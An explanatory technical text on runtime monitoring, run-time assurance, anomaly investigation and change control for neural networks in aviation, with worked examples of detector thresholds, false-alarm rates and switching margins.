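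In its guidance, EASA asks for monitoring of the network's internal picture of the situation as well as its input and output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* presents such a monitor for a network that locates the corners of a runway. The researchers broke the network's internal values down into 512 recurring patterns, some of which respond to features such as runway edges and threshold markings. The monitor checks for 34 of these patterns and rejects the network's answer if too few are present. It separated images with a runway from images without one with an AUC of 0.96. This was a fairly easy test, and a pilot is more at risk when the image does contain a runway but the network puts it in the wrong place.

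### A detector of unfamiliar images

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* includes a detector simple enough to calculate by hand. It reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. For each number, the researchers fitted a curve called a beta distribution to the values in the training images and marked off its extreme ends. The detector rejects an image if any of its four numbers falls in those extremes.

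Suppose the brightness of the camera's training images, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. The matching beta distribution has both of its parameters equal to 2, and the share of images darker than x is then

F(x) = 3x² − 2x³

Setting F(x) to 0.01 gives x = 0.059. The curve is symmetrical, so the brightest 1% of training images lie above 0.941, and the detector accepts images between these two values. An image with a brightness of 0.03 is darker than all but 0.3% of the training images, so the detector rejects it. At a brightness of 0.10, 2.8% of the training images are darker, so the detector accepts the image.

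With 1% cut off at each end, the brightness check alone rejects 2% of ordinary images. If the four numbers vary independently, the four checks together reject 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. The detector also checks each number separately, so it accepts an image whose brightness and saturation are each normal but never occur in that combination in the training data.

The researchers tried it on 2,212 simulated images of runways that the network had not seen in training, along with two other monitors. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the ODD. The other checked whether values near the end of the network lay in the range they had for correct detections. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images, by a strict measure of how well its box fitted the runway. The study reports each monitor's correct and needless rejections, from which the following shares can be worked out:

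| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors. This is a poor result, because rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The detector of unfamiliar images did hardly better than chance, while the monitor inside the network caught errors at about twice the rate of random rejection.

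The detector is meant to find strange images, whether or not the network handles them correctly. When the researchers added slight random noise, the network's error rate rose to 32%, and the detector rejected nearly every image, including all those the network got wrong. A medium blur like that of frosted glass raised the error rate to 39%, but the detector caught only 6 of every 39 errors, probably because such a blur hardly changes the four numbers. The researchers concluded that these monitors still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

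### Six false alarms a minute

A small error rate per image can still produce many errors an hour. If a monitor gives a false alarm on 1% of images and checks ten images a second, it produces 0.01 × 10 × 60 = 6 false alarms a minute, or 360 an hour, and pilots would switch it off.

One remedy for false alarms is to require several alarms in a row. If each image's result were independent of the others, three false alarms in a row would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. At 36,000 images an hour, that would happen about once every 28 hours.

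But consecutive images are correlated, as they were in the final test. Suppose the image after a false alarm has an 80% chance of causing another, while the overall rate stays at 1%. The 360 false alarms an hour then come in about 72 groups averaging five alarms each, and 64% of the groups (0.8²) last at least three images.

| Alarms required in a row | False alarms per hour, independent images | False alarms per hour, correlated images |
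|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 72 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 46 |
| 10 | Practically none | 10 |
| 30 | Practically none | 0.1 |

(The first row counts a run of alarms as one, which is why it shows 356 and not 360.)

When the images are correlated, the monitor has to wait for 30 alarms, which takes three seconds, to reduce false alarms to about one in nine hours. The camera's requirement leaves a reserve of five seconds, so the wait would use more than half of it.

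Waiting for an unbroken run of alarms also makes real problems harder to catch. If haze sets off the monitor on 70% of images, 30 alarms in a row will almost never happen. A rule such as "20 of the last 30 images" allows for gaps but causes a few more false alarms. Developers should choose the rule using recordings of whole flights, because shuffling the images removes the correlation between successive ones.

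### Run-time assurance

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a safe response. In *run-time assurance*, a monitor watches a complex controller and hands control to a simpler, verified system before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. The controller can then be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, because the safety argument depends mostly on the monitor and the backup. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) considers this the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove enough about the networks themselves. It identifies the standard ASTM F3269-21 and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance.

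A critical design decision is when the monitor should switch from the network to the backup. Suppose an aircraft steered by a network must stay above a minimum height and is descending at 20 metres per second. The backup takes one second to respond and then slows the descent by 5 metres per second every second. The aircraft loses 20 metres during the delay and 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres while it levels off, so the monitor has to switch at least 60 metres above the minimum. If the monitor checks the height ten times a second, the aircraft can descend up to 2 metres more between checks. Allowing for an altimeter error of 10 metres brings the total to 72 metres.

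The best record in service belongs to Auto GCAS, the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* reports that it saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft after its introduction in 2014. Auto GCAS contains no neural network, and the "complex controller" it guards against is the pilot. Its record is good evidence that an automatic takeover can work in daily operation, but weaker evidence that one would work with neural networks, which may fail more often than pilots do, or in stranger ways.

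Collins Aerospace applied the same arrangement to the Boeing collision-avoidance network. As Cofer describes it, the run-time assurance software predicts the other aircraft's path, and its own aircraft's path under two plans, one from the network and one from the backup planner. It then selects the plan to fly. The team tested the arrangement with various encounters, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. Cofer's presentation doesn't give success rates for these trials.

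Test aircraft can have several such layers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines an aircraft whose neural network sends its commands first through a run-time assurance module. A second monitor gives control to a safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds preset limits or the pilot asks for it. The crew can also change the module's settings or turn it off, so an inspector should check who may do that and whether everybody aboard can see when it is off.

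### When the monitor fails too

Critics point out that a monitor may have the same blind spots as the network. Suppose the camera's network misses 5% of aircraft and a monitor overlooks 10% of those misses, so that 0.5% of all aircraft go by without a warning or an alarm. The 10% is an average, and the monitor may do much worse on some kinds of aircraft. If it learned from the same training images as the network, and these contain hardly any white gliders, it may overlook nearly every white glider that the network misses.

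A different sensor helps more than a second program using the same image. A radar echo doesn't depend on the glider's colour, though a fibreglass glider may give a weak one. Even the Boeing arrangement appears to have a common weak point, since both planners rely on the position that the other aircraft broadcasts, and both plans may be dangerous if that position is wrong. Developers can estimate how far the monitor shares the network's failures by measuring how many of the network's known failures it catches, separately for each condition in the ODD.

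Switching to the backup can also cause harm itself. The backup may turn towards a third aircraft, or take over just as the pilots start a manoeuvre of their own. If the situation keeps crossing the limit for switching, control can jump back and forth several times a second.

A monitor makes things worse if its needless takeovers cause more accidents than it prevents. Suppose the network alone would cause an accident once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor prevents 90% of these accidents, or nine in 100,000 hours. If the monitor also takes over needlessly once every ten hours, there will be 10,000 needless takeovers in the same period. The benefit is lost if more than about one in 1,100 of them causes an accident. An applicant therefore needs figures for both the false alarm rate and the danger of a takeover, which is easy to forget.

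Separate limits for switching over and switching back prevent the jumping. Another remedy is to correct the network's commands gradually, which avoids a sudden handover. A *control barrier function* reduces the speed at which the aircraft may approach a limit as the remaining distance shrinks. For the minimum height, the rule might limit the descent in metres per second to a fifth of the remaining height in metres. The aircraft may then descend at 20 metres per second when it is 100 metres above the limit, but at only 2 when it is 10 metres above. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a research jet. The method needs a good model of how the aircraft moves and a limit that engineers can write as a formula. It therefore suits a minimum height much better than a requirement such as "do not miss gliders".

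The traffic camera's fallback is a message telling the pilots to rely on their own lookout. The arrival predictor can fall back on the same simple calculation used during a cloud outage. Both fallbacks need a person there to take over. The Level 3 applications in EASA's Proposed Issue 03 include operations where the human may be remote or absent, so their fallback would have to be safe without anyone's help.

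### Investigating an anomaly

Suppose that on a Tuesday morning the arrival predictor starts to place all flights of one airline four minutes too early. The response should go in roughly this order:

1. **Preserve the records.** Staff save the inputs, the outputs, the monitor's readings, the access logs and the version of every component. They copy the machine's memory before anyone restarts it, because a restart erases a flipped bit and may erase traces of an intruder.
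2. **Fall back.** Controllers switch to the simple calculation. If delay would be dangerous they do this first, which is why the recording should be automatic.
3. **Check integrity.** Engineers compare the model, the software and the settings with the signed originals, using a computer that the suspect machine can't influence.
4. **Find the cause.** They run the saved inputs through a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers.

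If the trusted copy gives correct times, the machine in service has a fault, which could be an altered file, a faulty update or a memory error. The integrity check may already have identified the cause, and repeating the run on the same machine helps show whether the fault is temporary.

If the trusted copy makes the same four-minute error, the engineers should look at the inputs. Perhaps the airline has started to fly a slower type of aircraft that was rare in the training data. In that case, conditions have changed and the model needs new data. If the airline says it never filed the speeds in those flight plans, someone may be sending false data, and the security team should handle the case. If the inputs are genuine and well represented in the training data, the most likely explanation is a defect that the tests missed.

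A backdoor would look the same, because the trusted copy also contains it. The engineers should search the affected flights for a shared feature, such as an unusual entry in the flight plan, and add it to the data from other flights to see whether the same error occurs. Until they can explain the error, it is safer to treat it as a possible attack, because people tend to stop collecting evidence once a case has been labelled "bad data".

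### What to check again after a change

| Change | Checks to repeat | Evidence that may still stand |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or labels | Data checks, with old and new data screened together, then all checks for new weights | Hazard assessment, if the use is the same |
| Weights | Final test by condition, proofs, search for backdoors, conversion, signature, monitor settings | Checks of the unchanged data |
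| Inference software or driver | Output comparison, execution time, signature, expected attestation measurement | Tests and proofs, if the outputs stay within the margin |
| Processor | The same as for software, plus protection against memory errors | The same as for software |
| Camera or lens | Match between the training images and the new images, final test, monitor settings | Output comparison on the processor |
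| Cloud provider | Supplier risks, contract, attestation, output tolerance, replay checks, outage plan | Tests and proofs, if the outputs stay within the margin |

New weights take the most work to check, even after a brief retraining. One training step on the small traffic camera changed all six of its weights and created a false warning about dirt. A team that retrains the full camera to find white gliders can't assume that it still finds helicopters.

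When a network's weights change, teams easily forget to recheck the monitor. If the monitor checks values inside the network, its normal ranges are based on the old weights and may not apply to the new ones. Raising an alarm limit because pilots complain is also a change, and it needs the same record and approval as a change to the model.

For the arrival predictor, the provider can run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks without showing controllers the new version's predictions. This tests it on current traffic without putting flights at risk. A trial in June won't include snow, so the provider still needs to test the new version on the stored winter flights.

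Sometimes only the system's use changes. If an operator moves the traffic camera from light aircraft to a drone without a pilot aboard, the hazard assessment no longer applies, even though every hash still matches.

### Models that learn in service

A model that keeps learning in service changes its weights after release, so the version in use soon differs from the tested version. If the traffic camera's model on each of 200 aircraft learned from that aircraft's flights, there would be 200 different models, and each would need its own evidence. Learning in service also gives attackers a way to poison the model by controlling the data it learns from.

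For now, EASA's proposed rules exclude neural networks that keep learning in service. EASA told Halldale that developers would instead train offline and release each new version through a controlled and documented change process. Organisations would have to set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep records that investigators can trace.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap calls for different assurance methods for "learned" AI, whose behaviour stays under the designer's control, and "learning" AI, which adapts during operation. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes the additional oversight for learning systems as runtime monitoring and continued evaluation of operational safety.

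How much monitoring is enough remains an open question. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that, before discussing a detailed route to approval, authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage degraded performance, data drift, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour. The paper sets no limits for any of these. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* likewise finds the practical guidance for the operational phase vague, or dependent on processes that developers and operators define themselves. The air navigation service provider would therefore have to propose its own alarm limit, such as 70 late or early predictions a day, and justify it to the authority.
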